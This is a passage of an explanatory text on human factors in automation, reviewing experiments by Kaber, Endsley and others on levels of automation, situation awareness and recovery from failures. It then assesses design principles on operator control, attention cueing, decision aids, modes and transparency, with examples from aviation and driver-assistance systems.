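Batch Processing shows the conflict most clearly, as it was one of the two best levels in normal running but one of the two worst for recovery. At this level, people lined up boxes for the machine to process in turn. When the automation failed, they took longer to regain control than people at other levels and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Automated Decision Making, which also involved queuing, had the same problem.

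Kaber and Endsley thought that people who queue tasks concentrate on what comes next and pay too little attention to what is happening now, including whether the machine has stopped. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, who only monitor a process, students under Batch Processing were busy and made every decision, but they did so some time before the machine acted. Being involved in decisions therefore protects people less if they make them long before the machine carries them out.

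Kaber extended the task in his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people worked on the boxes at one of five levels of automation while also monitoring a gauge. The automation was on for anywhere from none to all of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest. The level of automation affected awareness and performance with the boxes more than the share of time under automation did. The share of time had the larger effect on workload and on how well people monitored the gauge.

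Batch Processing also gave the best overall performance in that study. According to Willems and Heiney, it worked best with long periods of automation and infrequent periods of manual control. That study examined how to schedule manual work, while the earlier experiment examined recovery from machine failures at random moments, so the two results don't contradict each other. Kaber and Endsley later developed this combination of automation levels and changing control in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004).

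### Telerobots

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) replaced the boxes with a simulated telerobot (a robot that a person controls from a distance) that handled hazardous material. They again compared several levels of automation from the taxonomy. The higher levels improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people did better if they had worked at levels that left them more control. Those levels were also better for situation awareness.

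The telerobot results show the same conflict between normal operation and recovery in a more realistic task. They also match the 1995 experiment's findings on awareness, which makes the boxes task result the exception.

### When automation improved awareness

In the boxes task, students understood the situation better when the machine selected the option or shared in selecting it. They knew more about which boxes had priority and how much of the work on them was done. This was true even under Full Automation, where students had no part in the task. The researchers found no significant differences in what students perceived or in how well they predicted what would happen next.

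People who gave up decisions in the boxes task understood more, which is almost the reverse of Endsley and Kiris's finding that they understood less in the navigation task. Kaber and Endsley attributed the later result to workload, since someone who has to monitor, plan and choose while boxes close in from all sides has little time to look at the whole screen. This explanation fits the 1999 paper, which reported lower workload at the same levels where awareness was higher.

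The two findings can both be right if automation improves awareness by freeing time to look around but reduces it by removing the need to think. The first effect may be stronger when people are overloaded, and the second when they have time to spare. That would fit the autopilot results of Ephrath and Young, which Bainbridge cited. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied workload and level of automation together.

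The experiment raises a more serious difficulty for the theory. Endsley argues that involvement preserves awareness, and that awareness makes it possible to take over. But Automated Decision Making was among the best levels for understanding and among the worst for recovery, so good understanding evidently did not guarantee a good takeover. The link may be looser than in 1995 partly because the researchers measured the two in separate trials, so nobody knows what a student understood when the machine stopped. Recovery may also have depended mainly on having one's attention, and perhaps one's hands, on the current box.

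### The case for intermediate levels

Kaber and Endsley argued from these results that designers should look for intermediate levels of automation, at which person and machine share the work. Like Bainbridge, they objected to automating whatever the machine can do and leaving the operator the rest. They proposed dividing functions according to what the person and the machine can each do well, both in normal operation and after a failure. The operator would have enough to do to stay alert, and the machine would take over work it does faster.

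The evidence supports a fairly specific arrangement, in which the person plans and chooses and the machine helps to carry out each action as it comes. Action Support fits that description, and it worked well both in normal running and in recovery. The results don't support intermediate automation in general. Shared Control, Decision Support and Blended Decision Making, at levels 4 to 6, involved joint planning, which slowed people down. Batch Processing, one step above Action Support, led to poor recovery.

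No level was best on every measure. Under Action Support, students understood less of the situation than under Full Automation, and more boxes reached the centre than under Rigid System. How much a designer should value a faster recovery depends on how often the automation fails and what happens when it does. Accepting a slow recovery in return for better performance the rest of the time may be sensible if a failure only stops a production line, but it probably isn't in an aircraft close to the ground.

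Kaber and Endsley expected the benefits to carry over to nuclear power plants, refineries and foundries, with fewer accidents, less machine wear and less overtime. That was a large extrapolation from an experiment in which 30 students eliminated coloured boxes. Each student completed four trials, for a total of 120, or an average of 12 per level. Only half of the trials included failures, so the recovery results for each level are based on about 18 one-minute failures.

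The sessions were also too short for people to lose manual skills or tire of watching, and people have little reason to become complacent about a machine that fails three times in ten minutes. The experiment could test what happens when someone suddenly has to switch from one way of working to another, which is an important part of the out-of-the-loop problem, but it provided much less evidence about operators who have trusted the same system for years.

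The experiments also used a simple kind of failure, in which the machine stopped and the student took over the whole task. Problems are harder to notice when the automation keeps working, as in the China Airlines flight and the fuel leak that Norman described. Jamieson and Skraaning later argued with Kaber over the value of such models, but agreed with him that research should move away from "constrained artificial situations".

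Willems and Heiney tested conditions closer to real work, putting 16 professional air traffic controllers, with about 15 years' experience on average, through simulations on operational equipment. The controllers worked in pairs, one at the radar position and the other in a supporting role. They used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a full decision aid. The full aid predicted up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft would come too close together, and let a controller test a change of route, speed or altitude before giving the instruction.

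More automation generally went with lower awareness and higher workload. But awareness was lowest in the middle condition, which had limited automation, and the full aid did the most harm when traffic was heavy. The study is a poor test of Endsley and Kaber's proposal, because the controllers kept the final decision in every condition. It suggests, though, that a tool can reduce awareness without making anyone passive. The supporting controller looked less at the radar and more at the tool, and in heavy traffic had to choose between planning with it and helping a busy colleague. None of the controllers had used such a tool before the study, so some of the difficulty might have disappeared with practice.

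Testing the taxonomy itself with pilots took longer. In the summer of 2000, Kaber had an MD-11 simulator ready and had recruited private pilots in Mississippi to fly a re-creation of the approach to Cali, with a late change of runway. Airline pilots were to follow at a site near Atlanta's airport, but they needed a different scenario because they would already know how the Cali flight had ended.

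## The principles on what to automate and who decides

The experiments of the 1990s compared ways of sharing a task between a person and a machine, but their rankings changed with the measure used, and someone designing a cockpit needs clearer guidance. Endsley and her colleagues offered a list of principles in the handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness*, first published in 2003 with a second edition in 2012. The third edition (Endsley and Jones, 2025) covers automation in a chapter titled "Automation, AI and Situation Awareness".

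While Endsley was chief scientist of the US Air Force, her office published *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which gives nine guidelines drawn from the handbook. Her paper *From Here to Autonomy* has a longer list, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society picked out seven of that paper's recommendations in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (Endsley, 2019), her testimony to Congress on the 737 MAX crashes, gives seven principles that only partly overlap with the earlier ones.

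| Subject | Guidelines of 2015 | Later addition or rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How much to automate | Only where necessary, and at the lowest level necessary | 2017: only where necessary, to keep people engaged |
| Who is in charge | Keep the operator in control and in the loop | 2019: the user is in command and can always override |
| Complexity | Avoid the proliferation of modes | 2017: keep the system as a whole simple |
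| Fit with the user | No separate guideline | 2017: match users' goals and their idea of how the system works |
| Reliability | Required of attention cues | 2019: required of all automation, which must cope with bad data |
| Training | No separate guideline | 2019: let users practise with the automation and its failures |

Reliability comes first in the 2019 list because a single faulty sensor had set off MCAS. This is in slight tension with Endsley's automation conundrum, because operators are less ready to take over from a system that rarely fails. It still makes sense to reduce failures, but designers should not expect people to handle the remaining ones well.

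Four of the nine guidelines from 2015 are about making the automation easy to see and understand, through transparency, few modes, obvious modes and consistency. The other five are about how much of the work the person keeps. The explanation of one of these five also includes a rule about which kinds of work to automate first.

To compare these involvement principles, suppose a dispatcher at a haulage company has to send a lorry across a mountain range in winter. The company could buy one of three planners. The picker chooses a route and sends it straight to the driver. The ranker ranks several routes and lets the dispatcher choose. The checker looks for problems, such as a low bridge or a late arrival, in a route the dispatcher has drawn on a map.

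### Automate only where necessary

A designer who wants to reduce workload should improve the displays and controls first, and automate only if that is not enough. The U.S. Air Force supports this order because high levels of automation are expensive to develop, add complexity and mental work, and may lower the operator's awareness. If a lower level meets the performance objective, the designer should not automate further.

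The haulage company may not need any of the three planners. If the dispatcher is slow because road closures, forecasts and delivery times appear on separate screens, putting them on one map could remove most of the delay. The map would also help the dispatcher notice more, whereas the picker would save time by removing the need to look at this information.

The boxes experiment gives this principle some support, because people dealt with the most boxes at two of the lowest levels of automation. But fewer boxes reached the centre at higher levels, so even in this experiment the lowest level that works depends on what the designer wants to achieve.

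The main weakness of the principle is that it does not limit the objective for which automation may be necessary. If the haulage company wants one dispatcher to handle 200 lorries, it will find the picker necessary. A company could follow the principle exactly and still end up with an operator who has no time to understand what is happening. The principle does more good if the company applies it while still deciding how many people to employ.

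### Automate routine work and information before decisions

The U.S. Air Force recommends automation that carries out routine tasks or combines information for the operator. It says automation that generates options and makes decisions "should be regarded cautiously" because it is more complex and harder for people to understand and work with. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), a set of slides for a talk, accordingly separates support for situation awareness from decision aiding. For example, a system that supports awareness might show that snow will reach a mountain pass an hour before a lorry does, while a decision aid would recommend that the lorry take the valley road.

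The Air Force report bases this preference on several experiments, including Kaber and Endsley's work on levels of automation and changing control. People had less trouble staying aware when automation helped them gather information or carry out tasks than when it generated options or chose between them. Other experiments, including one on teams by Melanie Wright and Kaber (2005), suggested that automating decisions raised workload and generally helped only when workload was low. If this holds in practice, automating decisions will generally not help when staff are busy, which is when buyers mostly want it.

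Under this principle, the better tool for the dispatcher is a planner that combines the forecasts with the road closures, lets the dispatcher choose a route, and then sends it to the driver's navigation system. The picker automates the choice of route, which under the principle a person should make.

Leaving people to generate the options has a real drawback where machines are much better at finding them. A lorry with ten deliveries to make can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. The dispatcher will consider a handful of these, and a computer can quickly find a shorter route than any of them. Leaving option generation to the person makes much more sense when there are only three roads over the mountains and the difficulty lies in judging the weather.

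*Automation*, a chapter of the Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, instead bases the limit on uncertainty and risk. High levels of automation are acceptable for tasks with little of either, but for tasks with more, automation should at most suggest a preferred option. This seems a better guide for the haulage company, because it would let the computer set the order of the stops and leave the choice of mountain road to the dispatcher.

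The FAA chapter also advises against sharing some tasks too finely. Practised people perform some sets of actions together, quickly and with hardly any thought. Based on a 1996 study by Vortac and colleagues, the FAA advises designers to automate such a set completely or not at all, because automating part of it brings no benefit and may make performance worse. Action Support, in which person and machine both carry out the person's choice, did well in the boxes experiment, but the students were new to the task and had no such habits to disrupt, so an experienced operator might find the same help irritating.

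### Keep the operator in control and in the loop

This principle covers decisions within the task and decisions about the automation itself, such as when to switch it on. According to the U.S. Air Force report, operators do better if they are "active in making decisions about the autonomy and controlling its operation". Endsley also told Congress that the user should be in command because people bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, adapt better to unforeseen situations, and may know something the machine does not.

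*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) provides some direct evidence for leaving the final decision with the person. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made smaller tracking errors under both partial and full automation than when they did everything by hand, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

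*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), a proposed revision of the standard, cites similar evidence from air traffic control to support its recommendation to give users an active role. In the cited studies, controllers who only monitored traffic had lower awareness than those who controlled it, but sometimes judged their awareness to be just as good.

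The boxes experiment is the awkward case, because who selected the option made little difference to performance, and students understood more when the machine selected. But each box moved in a straight line at a steady speed, and students could see everything relevant about it on the screen. Choosing a mountain road or a target depends on information the computer doesn't have, so more can be lost when nobody thinks about the choice.

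Operators can also have formal control that is very hard to use. On the Indonesian 737 MAX, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots had to pull on the control column with more than 100 pounds of force to oppose it. US certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time. Other automatic trim movements on the 737 stop when a pilot pulls back on the column, but MCAS did not. Endsley therefore asked for an override that is simple and easy, such as the normal pull on the column.

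A cancel button on the picker would give the dispatcher little control if the route reached the driver before the dispatcher had looked at the weather, though the haulage company could still claim that the dispatcher was in control. The ranker is better because nothing happens until the dispatcher chooses a route, but a tired dispatcher may choose the top one every time. With the checker, the dispatcher has to come up with a route first.

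The drawback is that people sometimes decide badly or too slowly. A dispatcher who insists on a favourite road may send lorries into snow that the picker would have avoided. The principle can apply even when the machine would make some decisions better than the person, because it rests on the judgement that occasional poor choices do less harm than having an operator who cannot step in. That judgement will be wrong for some tasks.

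### Avoid queuing many tasks in advance

An operator who queues tasks sets up a series of actions and lets the machine work through them. Students who worked this way in the boxes experiment recovered poorly when the automation failed. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a flight management system, in which a pilot enters a sequence of route points in advance. It advises designers to avoid such queues, or to make the system especially transparent and find ways to keep the operator engaged.

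A dispatcher who plans 40 routes at six in the morning may remember little about any one of them by noon, when the pass closes, despite having made every decision. Planning each route shortly before departure would keep the details fresh. Alternatively, the planner could show the dispatcher the route again, with the current forecast, when the lorry is an hour from the pass. The picker, ranker and checker would all benefit from this, because planning many routes hours ahead can undo the advantage of having chosen them oneself.

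Applied strictly, the principle would rule out much of what makes automation useful. Airline pilots enter the route before departure partly because they have time then and may not have it later. The students' queues also worked well until the machine failed. The fallback advice about transparency and engagement is probably the more usable part of the guideline.

Endsley's other recommendations conflict with this advice. For teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Endsley wants people to give goal-level commands, such as "search this valley", and leave the individual steps to the machine. This lowers workload, but in effect it lets the machine generate its own long queue of tasks. The U.S. Air Force report acknowledges the problem and recommends extra measures to keep people informed about what the system is doing and will do next. It does not specify how much of the lost awareness those measures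 would restore.

### Cue attention only when the cue is reliable

Attention cueing directs a person to part of a scene or a subset of the information, for example by putting a box around a suspected target. This reduces the need to search, but people may look where the cue points and neglect the rest. The U.S. Air Force therefore warns that people will have great difficulty compensating for an unreliable cue.

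In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull tested cueing by having people look for military targets in simulated terrain. Participants found the cued targets more easily, but were more likely to overlook an unexpected target that the system had not cued, even though it was more important than the others. Making cues more reliable does not fully solve this problem, because a cue can be right every time it appears and still draw attention away from something else.

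Suppose the ranker colours 95 of every 100 dangerous stretches of road red. A dispatcher who checks the whole map might find some of the other five, but one who looks only at the red stretches will miss them all. The guideline gives no figure for "highly reliable", and the right figure must depend on how bad a miss is and how well people would search without help.

When people must take in new information quickly, the FAA chapter recommends cueing the most important items so that people deal with those first, but it adds that wrong cues may be harmful. It also suggests making automated and other indications equally prominent, so that people can look for evidence against the automation before they act. On the dispatcher's map, the forecast would then be as easy to see as the red road. This keeps most of the benefit of a cue, although a map is of little use if everything on it is prominent.

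Cueing is hard to avoid when there is too much to look at. A person who monitors 200 lorries cannot read 200 forecasts every hour and needs a way to decide which to read. The designer then has to work on making the cue a good one, and can at least test how often people catch the problems it misses.

### Prefer decision support that critiques

Decision aids may not help people decide better or faster, according to the U.S. Air Force report, although companies usually buy them expecting that they will. Advice takes time to weigh, and although good advice can help, bad advice does a lot of harm because it biases the person towards the wrong answer. If the aid is imperfect, the person and the machine together may be no more accurate than the person alone.

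The report therefore favours critiquing systems, in which the person makes a plan and the computer then points out possible problems with it. Because the computer responds after the person has decided, it cannot bias their first thoughts. Computers are also well suited to this task, since they can quickly simulate a plan under many conditions and find the ones in which it fails. The guideline equally supports aids that help people consider other options, other interpretations of the situation or a fallback plan.

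Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran an early test of how advice affects people in flight planning, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They started from the problem that the models inside planning software are often incomplete, so the software can work well for years and then fail in a situation its designers did not anticipate. They had 30 airline pilots think aloud while using different versions of a planning system to reroute a flight, for instance because of a storm.

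In one version, the pilots sketched alternative routes themselves, and the computer worked out details such as fuel use. In another, they could also ask the computer for a route that met conditions they set, such as a limit on turbulence. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. When its proposal was poor, pilots who received it automatically were more likely to accept it than pilots who had to sketch their own. The suggestion seems to have affected how they looked at the problem, not just which answer they chose.

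*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Both groups knew the work well, so they should have been able to question the advice they were given.

The U.S. Air Force report cites Layton and colleagues as evidence that critiquing works much better than giving advice. But their experiment mainly compared ways of proposing a route. It is good evidence that an early recommendation can mislead experts, but much weaker evidence that critiquing would have prevented this.

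Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested critiquing more directly in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Their program monitored laboratory staff as they worked out which antibodies were in a patient's blood, and alerted them when a step appeared wrong. Staff who received these criticisms made fewer errors than those who used the same software with the criticism turned off. This is encouraging, but antibody identification follows fairly well-understood procedures, which makes a competent critic easier to program. The experiment also compared criticism only with no criticism, so it doesn't show whether a critic is better than an adviser with the same knowledge.

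Suppose an icy bridge makes the mountain pass dangerous, and none of the planners has data about it. The picker sends the lorry over the pass. The ranker puts the pass at the top of its list, and the dispatcher starts by looking for reasons to agree. With the checker, a dispatcher who has heard about the ice can draw the valley route without seeing the pass recommended first. But a critic like the checker can still bias people towards whatever it measures. It may warn that the valley route arrives 40 minutes late, and the dispatcher may then change to the pass after all.

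Operators may also come to rely too heavily on a critic. Billings noted in 1991 that pilots had come to use warning devices as their main reminders after years of dependable service, although designers had meant them as a second line of defence. He discussed two take-off accidents, at Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988, in which the crews apparently did not check that they had set the aircraft up correctly, and the device that should have warned them also failed. Airline crews still had a checklist for this job. A dispatcher who knows that the checker will catch low bridges has even less reason to look for them.

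Critiquing has drawbacks in ordinary use too. The person has to make a complete plan before the system contributes anything, and may have to start again if the system finds a serious fault. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on a route may also defend it against a good objection. Critiquing best suits jobs in which people can make a decent plan by themselves and have time to revise it.

The FAA is more comfortable with ranked advice. Its chapter recommends that decision aids reduce the number of options and list them in order of priority, so the haulage company would choose the ranker if it followed this advice. The chapter also recommends that an aid estimate how certain its analysis is and alert users to problems beyond its capability. The advice to narrow and rank options conflicts with Endsley's preference for widening people's thinking. Narrowing the options saves time but causes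 trouble if it removes the right one. Layton and colleagues worried about situations in which a program cannot determine whether it has done so.

### What Billings and the FAA had in common with Endsley

Many of Endsley's involvement principles were already familiar in aviation. Billings started from the premise, also found in US regulations, that the pilot bears final responsibility for a flight. He argued from this that pilots must be involved and informed to be in command. Because automation can fail in unexpected ways, pilots must also be able to monitor it, and they can only do so if it normally behaves predictably.

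Billings's argument for keeping operators involved is partly about authority, while Endsley's is mainly about what a person knows when something goes wrong. If an experiment showed that passive operators stay perfectly aware, Endsley's case would lose much of its force, but Billings could still object to holding pilots responsible for decisions they had no part in.

He also wanted pilots and automated systems to monitor each other, because pilots make mistakes too. Pilots should know what the system is set to do, and the system should have information about what the pilot intends. One way to do this is to build a system that critiques the pilot's plans.

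The 2003 FAA chapter turned several of these ideas into requirements. Automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role", and users must have meaningful tasks whatever the level of automation. The FAA applied the standard to equipment it bought or built for itself, much of it for air traffic control. It approved a later edition, *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016), for use in all its departments.

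This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists draw on each other. The FAA chapter cites Billings for its rule about command and Endsley and Kiris for a rule about displays. Endsley cited the FAA standard when she told Congress that the user should be in command. The shared ideas probably reflect sensible lessons from the same accidents and experiments, but a rule's appearance in three lists does not count as three independent tests of it.

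The FAA's wording also shows how hard the principle of minimal automation is to follow. In 2003 the FAA allowed automation only if it improved the system's performance "without reducing human involvement, situation awareness, or human performance". Read literally, that would forbid most automation, since nearly all of it reduces human involvement. The revision that Cardosi and colleagues drafted in 2021 drops the phrase about not reducing involvement from that rule and requires automation to improve performance "by supporting users' tasks", though it keeps a separate recommendation to give users an active role. The newer rule is easier to comply with, but it gives designers less reason to leave anything manual.

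### When the machine may act first

Endsley allows exceptions to human control. In the U.S. Air Force report, a system may act without the operator's input if danger is imminent and the operator cannot respond or has too little time to decide. For example, a pilot may have lost consciousness, or a cyber-attack may require a response within milliseconds. The report still requires human decision making for attacks with weapons.

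Its best example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. The system continuously predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and works out escape paths. It takes control only at the last possible moment, flies the aircraft out of danger and returns it to the pilot with the wings level.

This counts as full automation, but the reasons for keeping people involved hardly apply to it. The pilot flies the aircraft except for the few seconds when the system intervenes, so there is no long period of watching. Because the system waits until the last moment, the pilot also has every chance to act first. The report is inconsistent about the pilot's authority during the manoeuvre. It cites the system as an example of automation that leaves no ability to intervene, but elsewhere calls for a manual override whenever a system acts by itself.

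An older device, the ground-proximity warning system, shows the risk of leaving the last step to the pilot. It warns a crew that they are about to hit the ground but does not steer. Billings credited it with a sharp fall in such accidents after airliners began to carry it in 1975. But Endsley cited Boeing data on such crashes over 17 years, which showed that pilots responded to the alarm wrongly, slowly or not at all in 26% of cases. Automatic recovery could have helped some of those crews.

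MCAS also acted without a command from the pilot, and it shows the danger of making such exceptions too freely. A system that acts without waiting for a command needs good evidence that its action is right, but MCAS relied on one sensor.

### The objection that involvement costs too much

These exceptions deal with emergencies. A broader objection is that following the principles sacrifices speed and efficiency every day to prepare for rare problems. The Air Force wanted automation partly to employ fewer people and act faster, and keeping a person actively involved in each decision limits both. The picker could plan thousands of routes in the time a dispatcher takes to draw one for the checker.

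Aviation gives this objection some support. By 1991, airlines had been flying highly automated aircraft with two pilots instead of a crew of three for about ten years. Billings reported that US accident rates had stayed level or declined in that time, and found no evidence that flying had become less safe. He still saw a problem, because automation had produced a new class of avoidable accidents. Forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75% by the end of the century, so a constant accident rate would have meant many more crashes.

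The record shows that a lot of automation is compatible with safe flying, but those airlines kept two trained pilots in command, so it isn't evidence that they could have automated the pilots' decisions as well. The FAA asks for a balance in which people can still recover from emergencies and run the system by hand if the automation fails. How much efficiency to give up for this depends on how often people have to step in and how much it helps when they do.

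In 2018, Endsley used test data from California to argue that cars still needed alert drivers. Waymo's cars had driven an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements of the automation in 2017, whereas human drivers averaged 491,641 miles between crashes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most disengagements would not have led to a crash. Waymo has since put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Its passengers do not have to stay aware of anything, although the company still employs people to advise the cars remotely when they get stuck.

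## The principles on modes, visibility and consistency

An operator who does part of the work still has to know what the machine will do with the rest. The remaining four guidelines from 2015 deal with this.

### Why each mode costs understanding

According to the U.S. Air Force report, designers add modes so that a system can handle different situations or suit different preferences. The drawback is that the system follows slightly different rules in each mode. Andre and Degani give another reason for modes, which also applies to household goods. Products gain functions faster than they gain buttons, so one button has to control several functions. Their example is a remote control for a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a film gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in video recorder mode. Nothing on the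 remote shows this, so the person has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

A system with n independent on/off settings has 2ⁿ states, since each new setting doubles the total. A system with k modes can have up to k(k − 1) direct transitions between them, because each mode can lead to any of the others.

Suppose a car has five such settings: cruise control, lane centring, a speed-limit warning, a lane-departure warning and automatic emergency braking. The manufacturer removes two of them by leaving emergency braking and the lane-departure warning permanently on.

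| | Five settings | Three settings |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2⁵ = 32 | 2³ = 8 |
| Possible direct transitions | 32 × 31 = 992 | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| Transitions that change only one setting | 32 × 5 = 160 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Pairs of settings that might affect each other | 10 | 3 |

The change removes three-quarters of the states and 94% of the possible transitions, and the driver loses only the ability to switch off two safety features.

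These figures exaggerate the burden on the driver, because nobody learns 32 states one by one. If the five settings work independently, the driver can learn what each one does and ignore the combinations. The serious burden comes from settings that affect each other, as when lane centring works only while cruise control is on. Such a rule reduces the number of states, but the driver has to learn the rule as well.

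The NTSB describes two modes in Ford's BlueCruise, one hands-free and one that requires hands on the wheel. In either mode, the driver can turn automatic emergency braking on or off, and can do the same with a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, which makes eight combinations. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is engaged, because switching it off removes a layer of protection. The change would also simplify the system by reducing the combinations to four.

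This count leaves out an unnamed mode. Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Below that speed, it can respond to them. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking when the sensors mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, which is more likely at high speed. The system therefore responds differently to the same event above and below 65 mph, which makes this a mode. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not specifically mention the threshold.

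### Making modes and states salient

A signal is salient if it catches the attention of someone who isn't looking for it. Movement, a sudden appearance or a large change in brightness can do this even at the edge of vision. A small text label is bad at this because people can read only what they look at almost directly. When one short word replaces another in the corner of a screen, the display changes very little, and an operator who thinks they know the mode has no reason to check.

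Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, criticised some car displays for a similar weakness. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the steering support was on but not working properly. A driver who was rightly watching the road would notice this only by chance. Without a warning sound, they might find out only when the car began to drift. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree off the road's direction starts to leave a 12-foot lane in less than two seconds.

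Carsten and Martens want drivers to be able to tell in one short glance whether a function is active. They add that drivers tend to assume an active system is working well and will warn them if it stops, so a light that shows only that the system is on can mislead them.

A display should also show which mode is armed, meaning ready to take over when a condition is met. The cruise control in Degani's car was in effect armed to take over at 40 mph. The display should show whether the operator or the system caused a change, since operators are less likely to expect changes they did not command. It should also show how close the system is to its limits. In 2018, Endsley listed this, along with modes and the state of the automation, as something to make salient.

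If a driver using BlueCruise in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel and shows a different icon. A driver who misses the icon and keeps their hands off the wheel gets the first warning after 15 seconds, by which time the car has travelled at least a third of a mile. If the system showed the 80 mph limit as the car approached that speed, the driver would have a chance to prepare.

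Designers can find some of these problems on paper. Andre and Degani argue that to predict a machine's next action, an operator must know its rules, notice the events that trigger a change, and know its present state. They want the display to show the present state so that operators don't have to remember it. A designer can therefore list the states and look for any two that look identical but respond differently to the same event.

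They divided the use of cruise control into five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. Two of these levels looked the same in Degani's car, and an indicator light could have distinguished them. The analysis can't show whether a tired driver would notice the light; that would take an experiment.

Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, drew up requirements from earlier research and five studies with 146 people in total. They concluded that a car must continuously show its current mode and how much time is left in that mode, in a form that is easy to understand and does not overload the driver. It should also show the next mode shortly before a change.

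Tinga and colleagues then built a display that conveyed the mode through the car's general ambience, and refined it in virtual reality with 18 people, who understood it well and found it fairly undemanding. But the five earlier studies relied largely on interviews, questionnaires and asking people to think aloud, so they are better evidence that people understand a display when asked about it than that a busy driver will notice it change. The team called for tests in driving simulators and on roads.

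Touch can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, as the experiment with vibrations on flight instructors' wrists suggested. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes 2014 work by Politis and colleagues in which drivers recognised vibration patterns that imitated spoken warnings, both alone and combined with other signals. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) collected drivers' remarks about automation they could feel through the steering wheel. Some found that a gentle force helped them understand what the car was about to do, but others found strong forces and sudden jerks intrusive. These individual comments do not show how common either reaction is.

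A signal is salient when it contrasts with its surroundings, so one red icon on a grey dashboard is easier to notice than any one of ten. Tinga and colleagues cite advice to use no more than five colours for information about modes. Carsten and Martens had a related objection to Tesla's detailed picture of the surrounding cars and lane markings. They thought it would build trust but keep the driver's eyes off the road for longer.

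Frequent warnings probably also become less effective. The NTSB cites a study in which drivers using partial automation that required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph, that is about once every three minutes. If a car used the same chime for an important change of mode, many drivers would probably mistake it for another reminder. It seems better to show the current mode quietly all the time and keep sounds and vibrations for changes that require the driver to act.

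### Consistency and the original idea of transparency

The consistency guideline covers wording, placement and the way the automation works. If the dashboard displays "lane assist" and the manual uses the term "steering support", a driver can't tell whether these are one function or two. Carsten and Martens found similar confusion across manufacturers. BMW marketed its functions as partly or fully automated driving, Volvo called the V90 semi-autonomous, and Tesla used the name Autopilot for a system that the driver had to supervise.

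Endsley's guideline concerns consistency within one system. Someone who rents a different car every month also needs consistency between makes, which no single manufacturer can provide. The NTSB found that the United States had no comprehensive guidelines for partial automation and recommended that the Department of Transportation write some.

Consistent placement helps people find information quickly, but it can make different things look alike. For example, the Airbus display window involved in the Strasbourg crash showed two kinds of descent target in the same place. Designers should therefore keep information in consistent places but make different kinds of it look different.

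Consistent logic means the same action has the same effect throughout the system. If pressing the brake switches off all the automation in a car, drivers may reasonably expect turning the wheel to do the same. According to the U.S. Air Force report, designers should make the difference clear to the operator when the system's behaviour has to vary between modes.

Transparency combines these ideas. In the first edition of the handbook, in 2003, Endsley and her colleagues described it as "the understandability and predictability of the system". A person may be able to predict a system without understanding it, or the reverse. A driver may have learned that the car always slows down at a certain bridge without knowing that an old speed limit in its map is the cause. Another driver may understand that lane centring needs visible road markings but be unable to predict when the camera will stop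 detecting them.

By 2015 the transparency guideline had become more specific. Under it, designers should clearly present the automation's goals and assumptions, what it is doing and will do next, and how much confidence to place in its data and algorithms. Endsley's 2018 slides use "transparency" only for why a system is doing something, "understandability" for what it is doing, and "predictability" for what it will do next.

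The 2003 version has an advantage over a list of things to display because it describes what the user should be able to do. A system that displays every item on the 2015 list would still not be transparent by the 2003 standard if users couldn't predict what it would do, perhaps because they had too much to read. Removing a mode or making the controls consistent can make a system more transparent by that standard without adding anything to the screen.

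### Endsley's six months with a Tesla

Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and judged it against her design principles, including these, in a study published as *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017). She was the only driver. She recorded her experiences with the car's automation, including problems with it and assessments of her own situation awareness.

She found mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and problems with driver training, distraction and forming an accurate idea of how the automation worked. The controls of a Model S from that period suggest how drivers could become confused. One pull on a stalk started the cruise control, and two quick pulls started the automatic steering as well. If the driver then turned the wheel to take over, the automatic steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on, whereas pressing the brake switched off both. A driver could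 therefore think the car was steering when it was only controlling the speed, or take the wheel and be surprised when the car accelerated.

Endsley also observed that automation replaces continuous control with a series of separate actions. A person driving by hand constantly makes small corrections. With automation, they have to decide whether to turn a function on, check that it has started, watch it, and decide when to turn it off. These decisions are more complex than ordinary steering, and drivers can lose track of the mode each time they turn a function on or off.

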